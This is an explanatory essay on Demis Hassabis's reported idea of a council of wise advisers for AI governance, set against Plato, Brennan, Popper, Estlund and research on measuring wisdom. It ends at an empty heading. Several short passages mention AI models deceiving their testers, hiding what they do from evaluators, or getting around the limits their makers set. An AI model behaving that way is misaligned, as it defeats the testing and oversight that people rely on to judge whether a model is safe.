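# A council of wise advisers to govern advanced AI: Hassabis's proposal and the practical problems of such bodies

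## What Hassabis proposed and what powers a council could have

A council of wise advisers is a small body that guides decisions about advanced artificial intelligence. Its members are chosen for their judgment, not elected by voters or appointed to represent a company, a country or a profession. The idea that such a council should guide the most consequential decisions about AI is associated with Demis Hassabis, a British scientist who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and later shared a Nobel Prize for work on predicting the shapes of proteins. The company, now called Google DeepMind, is a frontier lab, meaning that it builds the most capable AI models of its time, as do OpenAI and Anthropic.

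Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until August 2026 and has been its chair since. *The Future of AI* (2026), the transcript of a public dialogue he held in July with the computer scientist Wendy Hall, also lists him as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He made his main statements on how the world should govern AI before that change, while he ran one of the companies that a council would guide.

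Hassabis's original statement about the council has not been traced, so its wording, date and occasion are unknown, as are the decisions he had in mind. It is also unclear who first compared the idea to Plato's philosopher-kings, rulers who hold power because they know what is good. Only the outline, that the wisest people should guide the biggest decisions, can safely be attributed to him, and even that needs a source. Any more detailed version is an interpretation until someone finds the text. His views on related questions are much better documented, and they give a fair idea of why a person in his position might want such a council.

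At present, the labs make most decisions about advanced AI, and governments occasionally step in. In June 2026 the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules for either side. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

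### Why he thinks the decisions need more than the labs

Much of his case depends on what kind of AI he expects and when he expects it. Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He gave this definition in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, in a transcript published by Versolexis, and said he chose the human mind as the yardstick because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. Under this demanding definition, a system does not qualify if it answers a question brilliantly when it is put one way but fails an elementary version of it put another way. In the July dialogue he added that an AGI should be capable of the kind of invention the best scientists have managed.

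Hassabis thinks AGI is close. When DeepMind started in 2010, he and fellow founder Shane Legg extrapolated from trends in computing power and algorithms and guessed that building it would take about twenty years. He told Stebbings that they were pretty much on track, with "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that by May 2026 he was saying four years or even sooner, and in July he put even odds on 2030. These are more versions of one forecast than separate pieces of evidence, and his company gains when people believe them. Still, he has held roughly the same date for sixteen years, including years when hardly anyone else took the subject seriously.

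The date of AGI's arrival matters to a council because institutions take time to build. Hall does not accept that AGI will come by 2030, but she said in the July dialogue that if it did, the world would have four years to sort out global governance. A body that needs a treaty, a budget and an agreed way of choosing members could use up most of those four years before its first meeting.

Hassabis often describes AGI as ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, with the change unfolding over a decade instead of a century. He told Stebbings that the Industrial Revolution brought modern medicine but also enormous upheaval, and that he would like to handle the upheaval better this time. Asked about wealth collecting in a few hands, he suggested two possibilities without choosing between them: pension funds might buy into the big AI companies, or every country might set up a sovereign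 wealth fund to do so. Somebody would also have to work out how to share the gains if they appeared in only a narrow part of the economy.

His two main fears are more immediate. He worries that people or states will use the technology to do harm, and that AI systems will get around the limits their makers set as they increasingly act on their own. In an interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, also transcribed by Versolexis, he said that the public worries too little about both risks and that they could become serious within three or four years.

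Engineers can do a good deal about the second fear, but less about the questions that come after it, which no test of a model will answer. In his July 2026 essay on governing frontier AI, Hassabis wrote that even technical success would leave economic and philosophical problems, including "What values do we want to live by" (quoted in Reece, 2026). He also asked what would give people meaning and purpose, and how the human condition might change.

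In the July dialogue, Hassabis said that "the time is now for the humanities", and named philosophy and economics. (The transcript attributes the line to Hall, but the speaker refers to Hall's earlier report as "your original report", and the next remark treats the speaker as Hassabis.) An undated newsletter essay, *AGI*, quotes him as saying "We need philosophers", which the essayist interprets as a call for wiser humans in place of better machines. A request for philosophers could easily be retold as a request for wise people, but the two differ because a philosophy professor can have poor judgment.

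The second gap, which matters more for the council, is between wanting philosophers and economists to think about AGI and wanting them to decide anything about it. Google DeepMind already has a place for the thinking. The DeepMind Institute, which Hassabis introduced with Legg and James Manyika, publishes essays on the ground that AGI urgently calls for interdisciplinary work. One evaluates eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption, and another, by Stephen Cave, is about what kind of transformed society people should want. The essays may well influence someone, but a lab that disagrees with one can carry on as before. To be more than a second institute, a council needs some connection to the decisions themselves.

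Hassabis has also insisted for some time that governance must cross borders. One reason is practical: AI systems do not stay in the country that made them, so a rule that binds only one nation's labs leaves everyone exposed to the others. His other reason concerns who deserves a say. He told Fortune (2026) that the people making the technology "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S." In February 2025, just after the United States and Britain declined to sign a joint statement at the Paris AI summit, he said that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) noted that he had no specific plan for bringing them together.

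Hassabis said in that interview that AI is "too important for it only to be one set of people". This is in tension with his proposal, because a dozen wise advisers are still one set of people, even if they come from different countries. The two are compatible if the council only advises a wider body in which governments and the public have a say, or perhaps if it takes evidence from all of them before it decides. They are much harder to reconcile if the council makes the final decision.

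Hassabis's proposal reflects his disappointment with how the field has developed. He told Abram that he had once dreamed of researchers "contemplating this philosophically and carefully considering each next step". A review in The Wire of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, describes a more definite version of the dream, in which an international body would oversee the last steps to AGI. It would be modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund and run together. The review counts this plan among a series of failed experiments in governance, some of them DeepMind's own.

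Instead, the labs ended up in a commercial and geopolitical race after language proved easier for machines than even the optimists had expected and OpenAI released ChatGPT. At Stanford in 2026, Hassabis spoke of a "race to the bottom" among the labs, as McDowell (2026) reported. He also sees advantages in this outcome. The public gets to use systems only three to six months behind what the labs have, society can adjust gradually, and millions of users find faults that no in-house team would find. So he is not simply asking for the old plan back. A council could be a way to recover some of that plan's deliberation while keeping these advantages, but this is a guess about why the idea appeals to him, and he has not been shown to argue it.

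When interviewers ask him directly what he would set up, he describes more familiar bodies. Stebbings asked what he would do for AI safety if he had a magic wand, and he chose an international agency, perhaps like the International Atomic Energy Agency. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would feed their work into it, and researchers would help decide what to test for. His first example was deception, since a model that can deceive its testers can also get past the other safeguards. A model that passed might carry something like a quality mark. He said "ultimately it's got to be government" that vouches for the result.

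An agency like that mostly needs people who can build good tests. Whether a model deceives its testers is a hard factual question, but a competent laboratory can make progress on it. Wisdom matters more once the results are in and someone must decide how much risk is worth running, for whose benefit, and who may say no. If a council has a job of its own, it is probably in making those decisions. Hall was doubtful about relying much on personal character: "if everybody was like Demis we'd be all right", she told the audience, but they aren't, and some people in the industry are in it for money or power. She was talking about those who run the labs, but her point applies equally to anyone who might get a seat on a council.

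### Advice, veto and command

How much the quality of a council's members matters depends on the council's powers, which could be of roughly three kinds. With advisory power, it can make recommendations, but someone else decides. With veto power, it can stop an action but not order one. With directive power, it can order what others must do.

Suppose a frontier lab has finished a new model and wants to release it next month. The council has seen test results showing that the model sometimes hides what it is doing from its testers, and most members think the model is unsafe.

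A council with advisory power can send the lab a recommendation and its reasons, but the lab's executives decide what to do. They may postpone the release, add safeguards, or go ahead on schedule because a rival is about to launch something similar. If the recommendation is private, they can ignore it with little consequence. If the council publishes it two weeks before the launch, customers, employees and legislators can ask the company why it disagrees, and the company will be under pressure to answer. Two councils with the same formal powers could therefore differ greatly in influence, depending on whether the lab has to wait for the advice and reply to it publicly. A recommendation is also more serious for the lab if it goes to a government that can block the release.

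A council with a veto can block the release. The lab can then retrain the model and come back, or shelve it. The council cannot tell the engineers what to change, although in practice it can influence them considerably by saying what it would accept. But a veto covers only the actions listed in the rules. If the rules list only public release, the lab may go on using the model inside the company, perhaps to help build the next one, and the council has no say in that. A veto also doesn't help when the danger comes from inaction. If the members think the lab should warn its competitors about the flaw it has found, they have nothing to veto and can only give advice.

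A weaker form of veto is the power to delay. The British House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them, and a council might be able to delay a release by, say, six months. That would give outsiders time to examine the model without changing who makes the final decision. For a lab in a close race, though, a six-month delay could be nearly as bad as a refusal.

A council with directive power can order the lab to withhold the model, open it to outside testers, stop using it internally, or release it only to a few hospitals. It could also order a release that the lab does not want, if the members believed that the benefits to medicine were worth the risk. To use this power well, the members need to know which remedy will work as well as whether the model is dangerous, and that takes a technical staff and access to the lab's systems. The council is also largely responsible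 if the lab carries out its order and something goes wrong, whereas a lab that ignores good advice is responsible for the result itself.

The council may be mistaken about the model, too. If the model is safe, a mistaken letter does little harm because the lab can disregard it, while a mistaken veto keeps a useful product from people who would have used it. If the model is dangerous and the lab is determined to go ahead, a letter may achieve nothing, while a veto may prevent a disaster. Someone who thinks, as Hassabis does, that the worst outcomes are catastrophic and irreversible has a reason to want at least a veto, though anyone who doubts that the members would judge better than the lab's own staff has a reason to stop at advice.

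None of the three powers does much about a lab outside the council's reach. If one company obeys and a competitor abroad releases a similar model a month later, the public faces the same risk and the first company has lost its lead. Hassabis's insistence on international rules is partly a response to this problem. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body whose testing would at first be voluntary, which is close to advice. Later, models would have to pass before entering the US market, which is close to a veto but applies in only one country.

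### What the proposal leaves open

The outline of a council does not specify which of these powers it would have, and it leaves at least four things for someone else to decide.

The first is membership. "The wisest people" is a description that gives no test for whether a candidate qualifies. Hassabis's calls for philosophers and economists suggest some of the professions, but leave open how many seats there should be, whether people who work for the labs or own shares in them could hold one, and what to do if the wisest candidates know little about AI.

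Someone must also appoint the members, and each obvious option has a problem. Labs could choose advisers who agree with them, and governments could choose loyal ones. An international council would first need governments to agree on who makes the appointments. A council that fills its own vacancies would be independent of labs and governments but accountable to no one.

The council would also need a mandate, a written statement of which questions it may take up and what it may do about them. These could range from narrow questions with a deadline, such as whether to release one model next month, to much broader ones. Parliaments normally decide matters like how to divide the gains from AGI, and many parliaments would not let any committee decide what values people should live by. A council might be well suited to one of these questions and unfit for another. The mandate would have to specify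 whether members may raise a subject themselves or must wait for a lab to ask, since a lab that controls the agenda can keep awkward decisions off it.

Finally, a council needs a way to enforce its decisions when a lab refuses to comply. Even a formal veto needs a law, a contract or a government behind it. The council also needs to find out about a model before its launch, which depends on people inside the lab telling it the truth.

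## Plato's philosopher-kings and the argument that the wise should rule

Most arguments for government by the wise descend from *The Republic*, a dialogue that Plato wrote in Athens in the fourth century BC. Its main speaker is Socrates, Plato's teacher, who describes an ideal city to Plato's brothers, Glaucon and Adeimantus. Scholars disagree about how far Plato meant the city as a political proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* treats Socrates's proposals as sincere, but notes that some readers see the city as a picture of a well-ordered soul, or as a warning against trying to build it. Whatever Plato intended, anyone who wants the wisest people to guide decisions about AI relies on some part of the argument he gave Socrates.

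### From skill to power

The argument begins with the claim that ruling is a skill. In the first book of the *Republic*, a visitor called Thrasymachus says that rulers make laws for their own benefit. Plato has Socrates reply that people who practise a skill work for the benefit of those they serve. A doctor, as a doctor, aims at the patient's good, and a ruler, as a ruler, aims at the good of the people ruled. If ruling is a skill, people can be good or bad at it, as they can at medicine, and neither wealth nor popularity makes anyone good at it.

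Socrates then argues that this skill rests on knowledge, for which he sets a high standard. He says that many people who love plays and concerts can recognise beautiful things but can't grasp what beauty itself is, so they have only opinions about beauty, which fall short of knowledge. He thinks the same of justice and goodness. A ruler who knows what justice is can look to it when making laws, the way a painter looks at a model. Socrates compares a ruler without this knowledge to a blind guard, whom nobody would choose.

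Very few people have this knowledge. A philosopher in Plato's sense must love truth, learn quickly, remember well, and be brave and self-controlled, and Socrates calls such a nature "a rare plant". Though he expects to be laughed at, he concludes that until philosophers become kings, or kings take up philosophy seriously, "there can be no cessation of troubles" (Paul Shorey's translation in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930). He goes well beyond asking rulers to consult philosophers, because he also wants to keep out, by force if necessary, anyone who pursues power without philosophy or philosophy without power.

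If ruling takes knowledge and only a few people have it, then those few would rule well. To conclude that they *should* rule, one must also assume that ruling best gives a person the right to rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of the philosopher David Estlund, sets out a modern version of the argument that states this assumption explicitly: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and if there are such answers, the people who know them should rule. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny at least one of these claims.

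Adeimantus raises a more practical objection. He says that most people who carry on with philosophy after their youth turn into "strange monsters", and that even the best of them are no use to their cities. Socrates agrees, and answers with a story about a ship. The captain is taller and stronger than anyone else aboard, but he is a little deaf, short-sighted, and knows little about navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer. None of them has learned navigation, and they insist that it can't be taught and are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says it can. They pester the captain for the helm, drug him, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They call anyone who helps them an able seaman, and dismiss the one person who has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds as a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing.

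Readers usually take the captain to be the people of a democracy and the sailors to be its politicians. Socrates thinks the true pilot is useless only because the crew won't use him, and that it isn't his place to beg them to let him steer. Just as a sick person goes to the doctor, he argues, people who need governing should go to someone able to govern.

The story persuades partly because a ship already has a destination. A pilot knows how to reach a port, but usually someone else decides which port. The Greek word for the captain also means a shipowner, and an owner could hire a pilot, tell him where to go and keep the ship. Socrates doesn't consider that arrangement, because he thinks the philosopher knows where the city ought to go as well as how to get it there.

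### What Plato required of his rulers

Plato thought that clever, well-educated people could still be dangerous rulers. In Book III of *The Republic*, Glaucon says that the guardians, the class that protects and governs the city, are already well educated. Socrates replies, "I cannot be so confident." He also compares them to watch-dogs that may turn on the sheep. Later he says that gifted people do the most harm when they go wrong, since weak natures are hardly capable of great good or great evil.

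Plato has the city's future rulers tested from childhood to see whether they will hold on to the belief that they should always do what is best for the city. The testers try to argue them out of it or make them forget it, put them through hard work and pain, and expose them to frights and then to pleasures. Anyone who gives way is rejected.

The education lasts until middle age. According to Book VII of *The Republic*, children learn mathematics through play, because Socrates thinks nothing learned under compulsion will stick. They then do two or three years of physical training. At twenty the most promising go on to study how the sciences fit together, and at thirty the best of them begin five years of dialectic, the practice of questioning first principles and defending an account of them against every objection. Socrates won't let them start earlier because young people who discover argument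 use it for fun, tearing at everyone "like puppy-dogs", and end up believing nothing. They then spend fifteen years in military commands and other offices, which test whether they stand firm under temptation. At fifty, those who have done well at everything come to know the good itself and begin taking turns at ruling.

Plato's philosopher-kings always live without wealth or private families. They may own nothing beyond necessities and may not close their doors to visitors. They eat together like soldiers, receive only enough pay to cover the year's expenses, and may not even touch gold or silver. Socrates says that if they ever acquired houses and money of their own, they would become "enemies and tyrants" to the other citizens.

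The last safeguard is that philosophers prefer thinking to governing, so the law has to compel them to take their turn. Socrates considers this reluctance a great advantage, because people who want office fight over it. He says the best-governed state is the one "in which the rulers are most reluctant to govern". The Stanford Encyclopedia counts reluctance as one of Plato's two main reasons for choosing philosophers, along with their knowledge of what is good.

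Few modern admirers would defend the rest of the scheme. The citizens are raised to believe what Socrates calls a "royal lie," that God mixed gold into the rulers, silver into their helpers, and brass or iron into farmers and craftsmen. To found the city, the philosophers would send everyone over ten into the country and bring up the remaining children themselves. Socrates expects all the citizens to agree that philosophers should rule, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that agreement based on propaganda isn't worth much.

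### How a council on AI compares

A council of wise advisers starts where Plato does, by selecting people for wisdom and assuming that some questions are too important to leave to ordinary politics. It assumes the same about commercial competition, which currently settles more of these questions than politics does. The frontier labs in their race look rather like Plato's sailors fighting over the helm, and a supporter of the council could fairly say that someone should be working out the course, as Plato's navigator does by studying the stars.

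There isn't time to train a council as Plato proposed, though. His rulers are selected at twenty and take power at fifty, while Hassabis expects AGI in about four years. A council would therefore have to recruit people who are already distinguished, and nobody has tested their characters in the way Plato wanted. A physics prize, for example, is a poor guide to how the winner would react if an AI company offered to fund a new research centre.

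In Book VI of Plato's Republic, Socrates describes how friends and fellow citizens flatter and honour a gifted young person whom they expect to become powerful, hoping to get hold of that power in advance. A lab that expected a council to be set up could do the same to the council's likely members, offering them grants, invitations and advisory posts years before the first meeting.

Members would also keep their careers and interests. They might own technology shares, have former students working at the labs, or hope for a job there later. The council could copy part of Plato's rule about property by requiring them to sell the shares and refuse money from AI companies during their terms and for some years afterwards. It could do much less about members' friendships or their wish to stay on good terms with important people.

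Reluctance to rule would be even harder to reproduce. A seat would be a great honour, so many people would want one, and a body without the force of law couldn't compel unwilling people to serve. If the selectors favoured candidates who seemed reluctant, people who wanted a seat would soon pretend to be.

Plato gives his philosophers no procedure for breaking a tie because he thinks they all know the same good. A dozen real advisers, however, will sometimes split over whether to release a model, even after reading the same test results. If they vote seven to five and the selectors did their job, the five are as wise as the seven, so the decision rests on majority rule as well as wisdom.

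How much the council would differ from Plato's scheme depends mostly on its powers. If it could direct the labs, its members would be something like philosopher-kings for one industry. If it could only advise, it would lack the union of wisdom and power that Plato considered essential, and most of the objections to his scheme would apply less strongly, to varying degrees.

### Brennan's version

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, revived the case for rule by the knowledgeable in his 2016 book *Against Democracy*. He defends epistocracy, meaning any system that gives more political power to people with more knowledge. In a summary published by the University of Oslo, he calls democracy the best political system tried so far but objects that it gives citizens an incentive to stay ignorant. One vote almost never changes a result, so a voter who spends weeks studying trade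 policy gets hardly any benefit from the effort. He presents epistocracy as another form of rule by the many, unlike Plato's rule by a few.

A review of the book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes several ways to do this. Citizens might have to pass an exam, perhaps the civics part of the US citizenship test, to vote or to earn extra votes. Another option is an "epistocratic council" that could veto any democratic decision. This is the closest idea in the modern literature to a council of wise advisers with veto power, but Brennan's council would check voters and their representatives, while one for AI would mostly check companies.

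Brennan justifies all this with his competence principle, which he stated earlier in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. It holds that people who make high-stakes decisions and force them on others must be competent and reasonable, and must decide competently and reasonably. His main analogy is a jury. If jurors convict a defendant after ignoring the evidence, or because they dislike the defendant's looks, the defendant has a strong complaint even if the verdict is right. Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against an ignorant electorate, because they can't escape its decisions either.

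A frontier lab may employ some of the most knowledgeable people in the world, but the principle also covers how they decide, and staff who cut testing short because a rival is about to launch have not decided competently. The principle doesn't fit a lab perfectly, because a company that releases a model doesn't force it on people the way a state enforces a law. Still, the people the model harms may have had no more choice than Brennan's defendant. The council would also violate the principle if its members, however admirable, met only twice a year and skimmed a summary of the test results.

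Brennan's reforms mostly reward factual knowledge, which a civics exam can test because its questions have right answers. Being among the "wisest" takes much more than factual knowledge, and whether anyone can measure wisdom is a separate question.

### Planning for bad rulers

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that Plato had asked the wrong question. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, written during the Second World War and published in 1945, he argues that anyone who asks who should rule is bound to answer something like "the best" or "the wisest", since nobody would recommend the greatest fool. He calls this answer "quite useless". He says everybody admits that real rulers are often neither good nor wise, so political thought should start there and ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage.

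Popper thinks that Plato's question of who should rule tacitly assumes that political power is unchecked, so that the only task left is to give it to the right people. He points out that even a tyrant depends on secret police and hangmen and has to make concessions to them. Popper wants to create such limits deliberately by setting some powers against others. He defines democracy as a government that people can get rid of without bloodshed. He doesn't promise that its policies will be better than a benevolent tyrant's, but he would rather put up with a bad policy that citizens can work to change than submit to a tyranny, however wise.

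He also makes a less convincing logical argument. If the wisest person has absolute power and wisely concludes that the majority should rule instead, the principle that the wisest should rule seems to require its own abolition. But this is a problem only for someone who holds the principle without exceptions. A council that concluded that parliaments should take over its work would not be acting absurdly.

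The practical argument applies almost unchanged to a council on AI. The members might turn out to be foolish, or a lab might buy off some of them. Unless someone can remove them, overrule them or at least see their reasons, how well the council works depends on who is appointed. Popper warns about this, saying that a system that relies on finding the right leaders gives its institutions the job of picking them, which is more than an institution can reasonably do.

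Popper is a little unfair to Plato, who worried a great deal about bad rulers. Plato's ban on guardians owning property is a severe institutional check, but nobody outside the guardian class could enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia defends Plato against part of Popper's wider charge of totalitarianism, since the rulers are supposed to help individual citizens as well as the city. But it accepts that the ideal city gives all political power to one group and offers everyone else no alternative.

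Popper himself supplies part of the best reply to his argument when he concedes that institutions are like fortresses, which "must be well designed and manned". Even with checks in place, someone has to hold office, and it matters who does. Courts have appeals and rules of evidence, but people still care who the judges are.

This reply is stronger in the case of AI, because Popper's method depends on correcting mistakes and some mistakes with AI are permanent. Citizens can dismiss a government when they see that its policy has failed, but no election can get back the copies of a dangerous model once a company has published it for anyone to download. A person who expects irreversible mistakes has good reason to want excellent judgment before the decision as well as accountability after it. But a council can make irreversible mistakes too, for instance by ordering a release that the lab had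 wanted to delay. That seems a good reason for caution about giving a council directive power, as Popper would argue.

### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, accepts far more of Plato's argument than Popper does. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which. But he denies that better judgment gives anyone authority. He calls the step from "I know best" to "you must obey me" the expert/boss fallacy.

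Estlund gives the example of a doctor, whom it makes sense to defer to about an illness, but whose right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. The patient can hear the diagnosis and still refuse treatment. Plato used doctors to make nearly the opposite point, that the ruled should go to the ruler just as the sick should go to the physician. Most people have never consented to their government the way a patient consents to surgery, so political authority needs some other basis, and Estlund argues that expertise can't provide it.

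Estlund's reason is that nobody may legitimately have authority over others without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. "Qualified" excludes crazy or vicious views but still covers a wide range of people who disagree. In his view, no proposed group of experts meets this condition. In a 2006 exchange on Cato Unbound, an online magazine of debates, he considered giving more power to college graduates or economists. A citizen could suspect that such a group has biases that outweigh the benefit of its education. Estlund does not claim that this suspicion is correct. He rejects the group's claim to more power because the suspicion is reasonable, given the history of such claims.

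Landa and Pevnick (2019) separate two worries about giving power to those who know best. People will reasonably disagree about who those people are, and even if they could agree, the knowledgeable group might be biased, perhaps without realising it, in ways that spoil its decisions. Both worries apply more strongly to a council on AI than to a panel of economists, since economists at least have examinations and a body of shared results. A devout Muslim, a trade unionist and a venture capitalist may have quite different ideas of what a wise person is like, and all three could be reasonable. If most of the members came from a few rich countries and had spent their lives around universities and technology companies, people elsewhere could also doubt that the council would notice what mattered to them.

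Critics dispute Estlund's acceptability condition. The economist Bryan Caplan, his opponent in the Cato Unbound exchange, replied that "because I know best", if true, is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that general acceptability was close to a circular defence of democracy. Mulligan argues that Estlund's objection would also defeat democracy and every other plausible system, because any way of distributing power, including one vote each, will be objectionable to some reasonable person.

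Estlund defends equal votes on the grounds that they don't require anyone to accept a neighbour as their superior, whereas rule by experts does. This seems a real difference, though it doesn't show that majorities have a right to command. It is a particular problem for a council, because calling its members the wisest people available ranks them above everyone else from the start.

Brennan has a cleverer answer. In a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he says the fallacy is to think that expertise is *sufficient* reason for one person to hold power over others. He claims instead that incompetence can be a reason to deny someone power. A surgeon has no right to operate on strangers, but a hospital can still bar an untrained person from the operating theatre without committing the fallacy. Similarly, a council's defenders could argue only that people who decide recklessly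 shouldn't have the last word on dangerous models, without claiming that wisdom gives anyone a right to rule.

This helps less than it first appears to, because someone still has to decide who counts as incompetent, and reasonable people can dispute that decision too. Brennan partly concedes this when he says that restricting the vote may be unjust, though less unjust than letting everyone vote. Disqualifying one group also doesn't establish who should replace it. If the labs are unfit to decide alone, their power could go to a legislature, a regulator or a jury of citizens just as well as to twelve wise advisers.

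Estlund's objection therefore counts against any power to command, including a veto, which is the power to order a lab to stop. A council could still have a veto under this objection, but its members' right to use it would have to come from a law, a treaty or a vote, not from their wisdom.

### Whether anyone is an expert on ends

So far both sides have accepted that some people know better than others. That is easy to accept about means, such as whether a safeguard will hold, but less obvious about aims. Hassabis's call for philosophers and economists was partly about aims, since he told Axios he wanted them to consider "what do we want the world to be like". Plato's analogy of the ship's pilot doesn't help much with that question, because a pilot's skill is in reaching a port and the question is which port to sail for.

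People can check expertise about means by its results, such as whether ships arrive or patients get better. Nobody can check in this way whether a life of leisure is better than a life of work. Plato's test for knowing the good is whether a person can define it and defend the definition against all objections. But a person might survive every objection and still be wrong, if the objections weren't good enough, and philosophers who are very skilled at this have disagreed about the good ever since. Even Socrates, when Glaucon asks him to explain dialectic fully, says he can't be sure that what he would describe is the reality.

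One response to Plato is to deny that there is any truth about ends to know. Daniel Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, points out that if no political decision is better than another and nobody knows better than anyone else, it is difficult to make sense of criticising politicians or preferring one candidate to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar reply on Plato's behalf. Someone can reject his particular picture of the good and still think that some psychological capacities are good for the people who have them, and a state that was truly sceptical about this would find it hard to run schools.

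Expertise can also help because many arguments about ends are partly about facts. Suppose a new model would speed up drug research but put a million people out of work within two years. Two council members may seem to have different values when they disagree about how quickly the displaced workers will find new jobs. Economists can help with that question. Philosophers can notice that someone has counted future patients but ignored the workers' children, or is using "progress" in two senses. People can get better at these skills with practice.

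But suppose that the two members now agree on every number, yet one would still accept the unemployment for the sake of the cures and the other wouldn't. It's hard to see what further expertise would settle their disagreement, or how outsiders could tell who had it. It seems that some people reason about ends better than others, enough to be worth listening to, but that their advantage is too small and too hard to verify to justify obeying them.

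Even if moral experts exist and everyone can identify them, people may still value making their own decisions, including worse ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers this perhaps the most interesting objection to Plato, but says it is by no means easy to defend. It asks who holds power over large cultural forces when politics does not control them. For AI, it is fairly clear that if no council, parliament or regulator makes these decisions, a few executives make them rather than the public. The case for self-determination, though a strong argument against rule by the wise, is therefore an equally strong argument against leaving things as they are.

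### When the wise only advise

Much of Plato's argument still applies to a council that advises without claiming a right to be obeyed. Governing AI takes skill, that skill depends partly on knowledge, and some people know more than others, so decision-makers would be foolish not to consult them. Estlund can accept this because the decision-makers remain free to reject the advice. Reasonable people who doubt that the advisers are wise can judge the reasons they give instead.

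Disagreement among the members is also less of a problem when the council only advises. Indecision is dangerous in a ruler, but a minister can use a report that the council split seven to five and what it split over. On questions about which goals to pursue, the council could explain what each choice would sacrifice and whom it would hurt, then leave the decision to people who answer to the public.

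Plato's rule about money still matters as much. An adviser with shares in a lab can do a lot of harm without any formal power, because the advice looks disinterested. Popper's worry also still applies. If ministers routinely accept the council's recommendations, perhaps because the subject is technical and nobody wants to be blamed for a disaster, its members will rule in practice, with fewer checks than a body with acknowledged power.

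The opposite outcome, that the council is ignored, may be more likely. The pilot in Plato's story was free to give advice, but the sailors dismissed him as a star-gazer. According to the Seventh Letter, which Plato may not have written, he had a similar experience when he sailed to Syracuse to interest its young ruler, Dionysius II, in philosophy. Dionysius liked being known for having a philosopher at court, but he governed much as he had before.

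## Who would sit on the council and how well they would judge

If Estlund is right, the members' wisdom can't give them a right to be obeyed, but it is still the main reason to have such a council instead of an ordinary regulator. The idea therefore depends on whether someone can find unusually wise people, and whether those people would judge better than whoever would otherwise decide.

### Whether anyone can measure wisdom

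Psychologists have been trying to measure wisdom since the 1980s. Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin developed the best-known method, treating wisdom as expert knowledge about how to live. They gave people a short description of a stranger's problem, such as a phone call from a friend who wants to commit suicide, and asked them to think aloud about it. Raters scored the answers on seven-point scales for broad knowledge of life, practical knowledge of how to deal with it, a sense of how a problem fits into the rest of a person's life, acceptance that people have different values, and sensible handling of uncertainty.

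The scores match ordinary opinions about wisdom fairly well. In *People nominated as wise*, a 1995 study, Baltes's group tested distinguished people whom others had named as wise. They did as well as older clinical psychologists, who had scored highest in earlier research. Staudinger (1997) reported a correlation of 0.79 between the Berlin scores and lay people's ratings of the same answers, where 1 is perfect agreement. The method also measures something that other tests mostly miss. In one study that Grossmann (2017) reviews in *Wisdom in Context*, standard measures of intelligence and personality accounted for only 14% of the variation in wise thinking, so a committee that selected for brilliance alone would mostly not be selecting for wisdom.

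Clinical psychologists may do so well on the test because psychologists designed it, and the 1995 study was partly meant to check for this bias. A bigger worry for a council is that the test measures how well people talk about a stranger's troubles, whereas advising on a model release would involve the members' own reputations and perhaps their friends' companies.

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, has studied how much such circumstances matter. He looks for four habits of reasoning: recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, considering perspectives broader than the issue at hand, expecting that situations may change, and trying to reconcile different opinions. In some of his studies, people read newspaper articles about a conflict in an unfamiliar country, or letters to an advice columnist. One letter came from a woman whose sister-in-law had ordered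 an expensive headstone for her own parents and expected her brothers to share the bill. An interviewer asked the readers what would happen next, why, and what should be done, and the researchers scored the answers for the four habits.

In *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges*, Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen used a diary to test how steady these habits are. Each day for nine days, they asked 152 people in Germany, with an average age of 27, to describe something bad that had happened the day before and how they had responded. Most of the incidents were arguments. Some people were wiser than others on average, but, as Jarrett (2016) explains in *Wisdom is more of a state than a trait*, one person's wisdom varied more from incident to incident than average wisdom varied from person to person. The researchers concluded that it would take at least nine tests to get a reasonable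 idea of how wise somebody generally is.

These were young Germans reporting on their own quarrels, so the exact result probably does not apply to a retired judge considering an AI model. But other research also suggests that the situation matters a great deal. Grossmann concludes in his review that people think less wisely when their own interests are involved, and that a more detached view helps. *Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, 2021) tested one way to encourage detachment. For a month, some participants wrote about each day's most important experience in the third person, and their reasoning about personal conflicts became wiser.

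A reputation for wisdom is evidence of how someone behaved in the situations that earned it. A diplomat who was patient in peace talks might be vain and stubborn about a technology she had publicly praised for ten years. Members would probably also reason worse about decisions that affect their own money or friends, which gives a council a reason, besides the usual one of fairness, to keep them away from those decisions.

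Selectors are unlikely to give former presidents nine wisdom tests, and candidates who wanted a seat would soon learn which answers the raters preferred. Questionnaires that ask people to rate their own wisdom would be even easier to game. It may be more practical to choose reasonably good people and arrange the work so that they reason well. Having members work together might help, since people in the diary study handled difficulties more wisely when others were present than when they were alone. A council could also ask each member to write down how the decision would look to somebody with no connection to it.

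### How well experts predict

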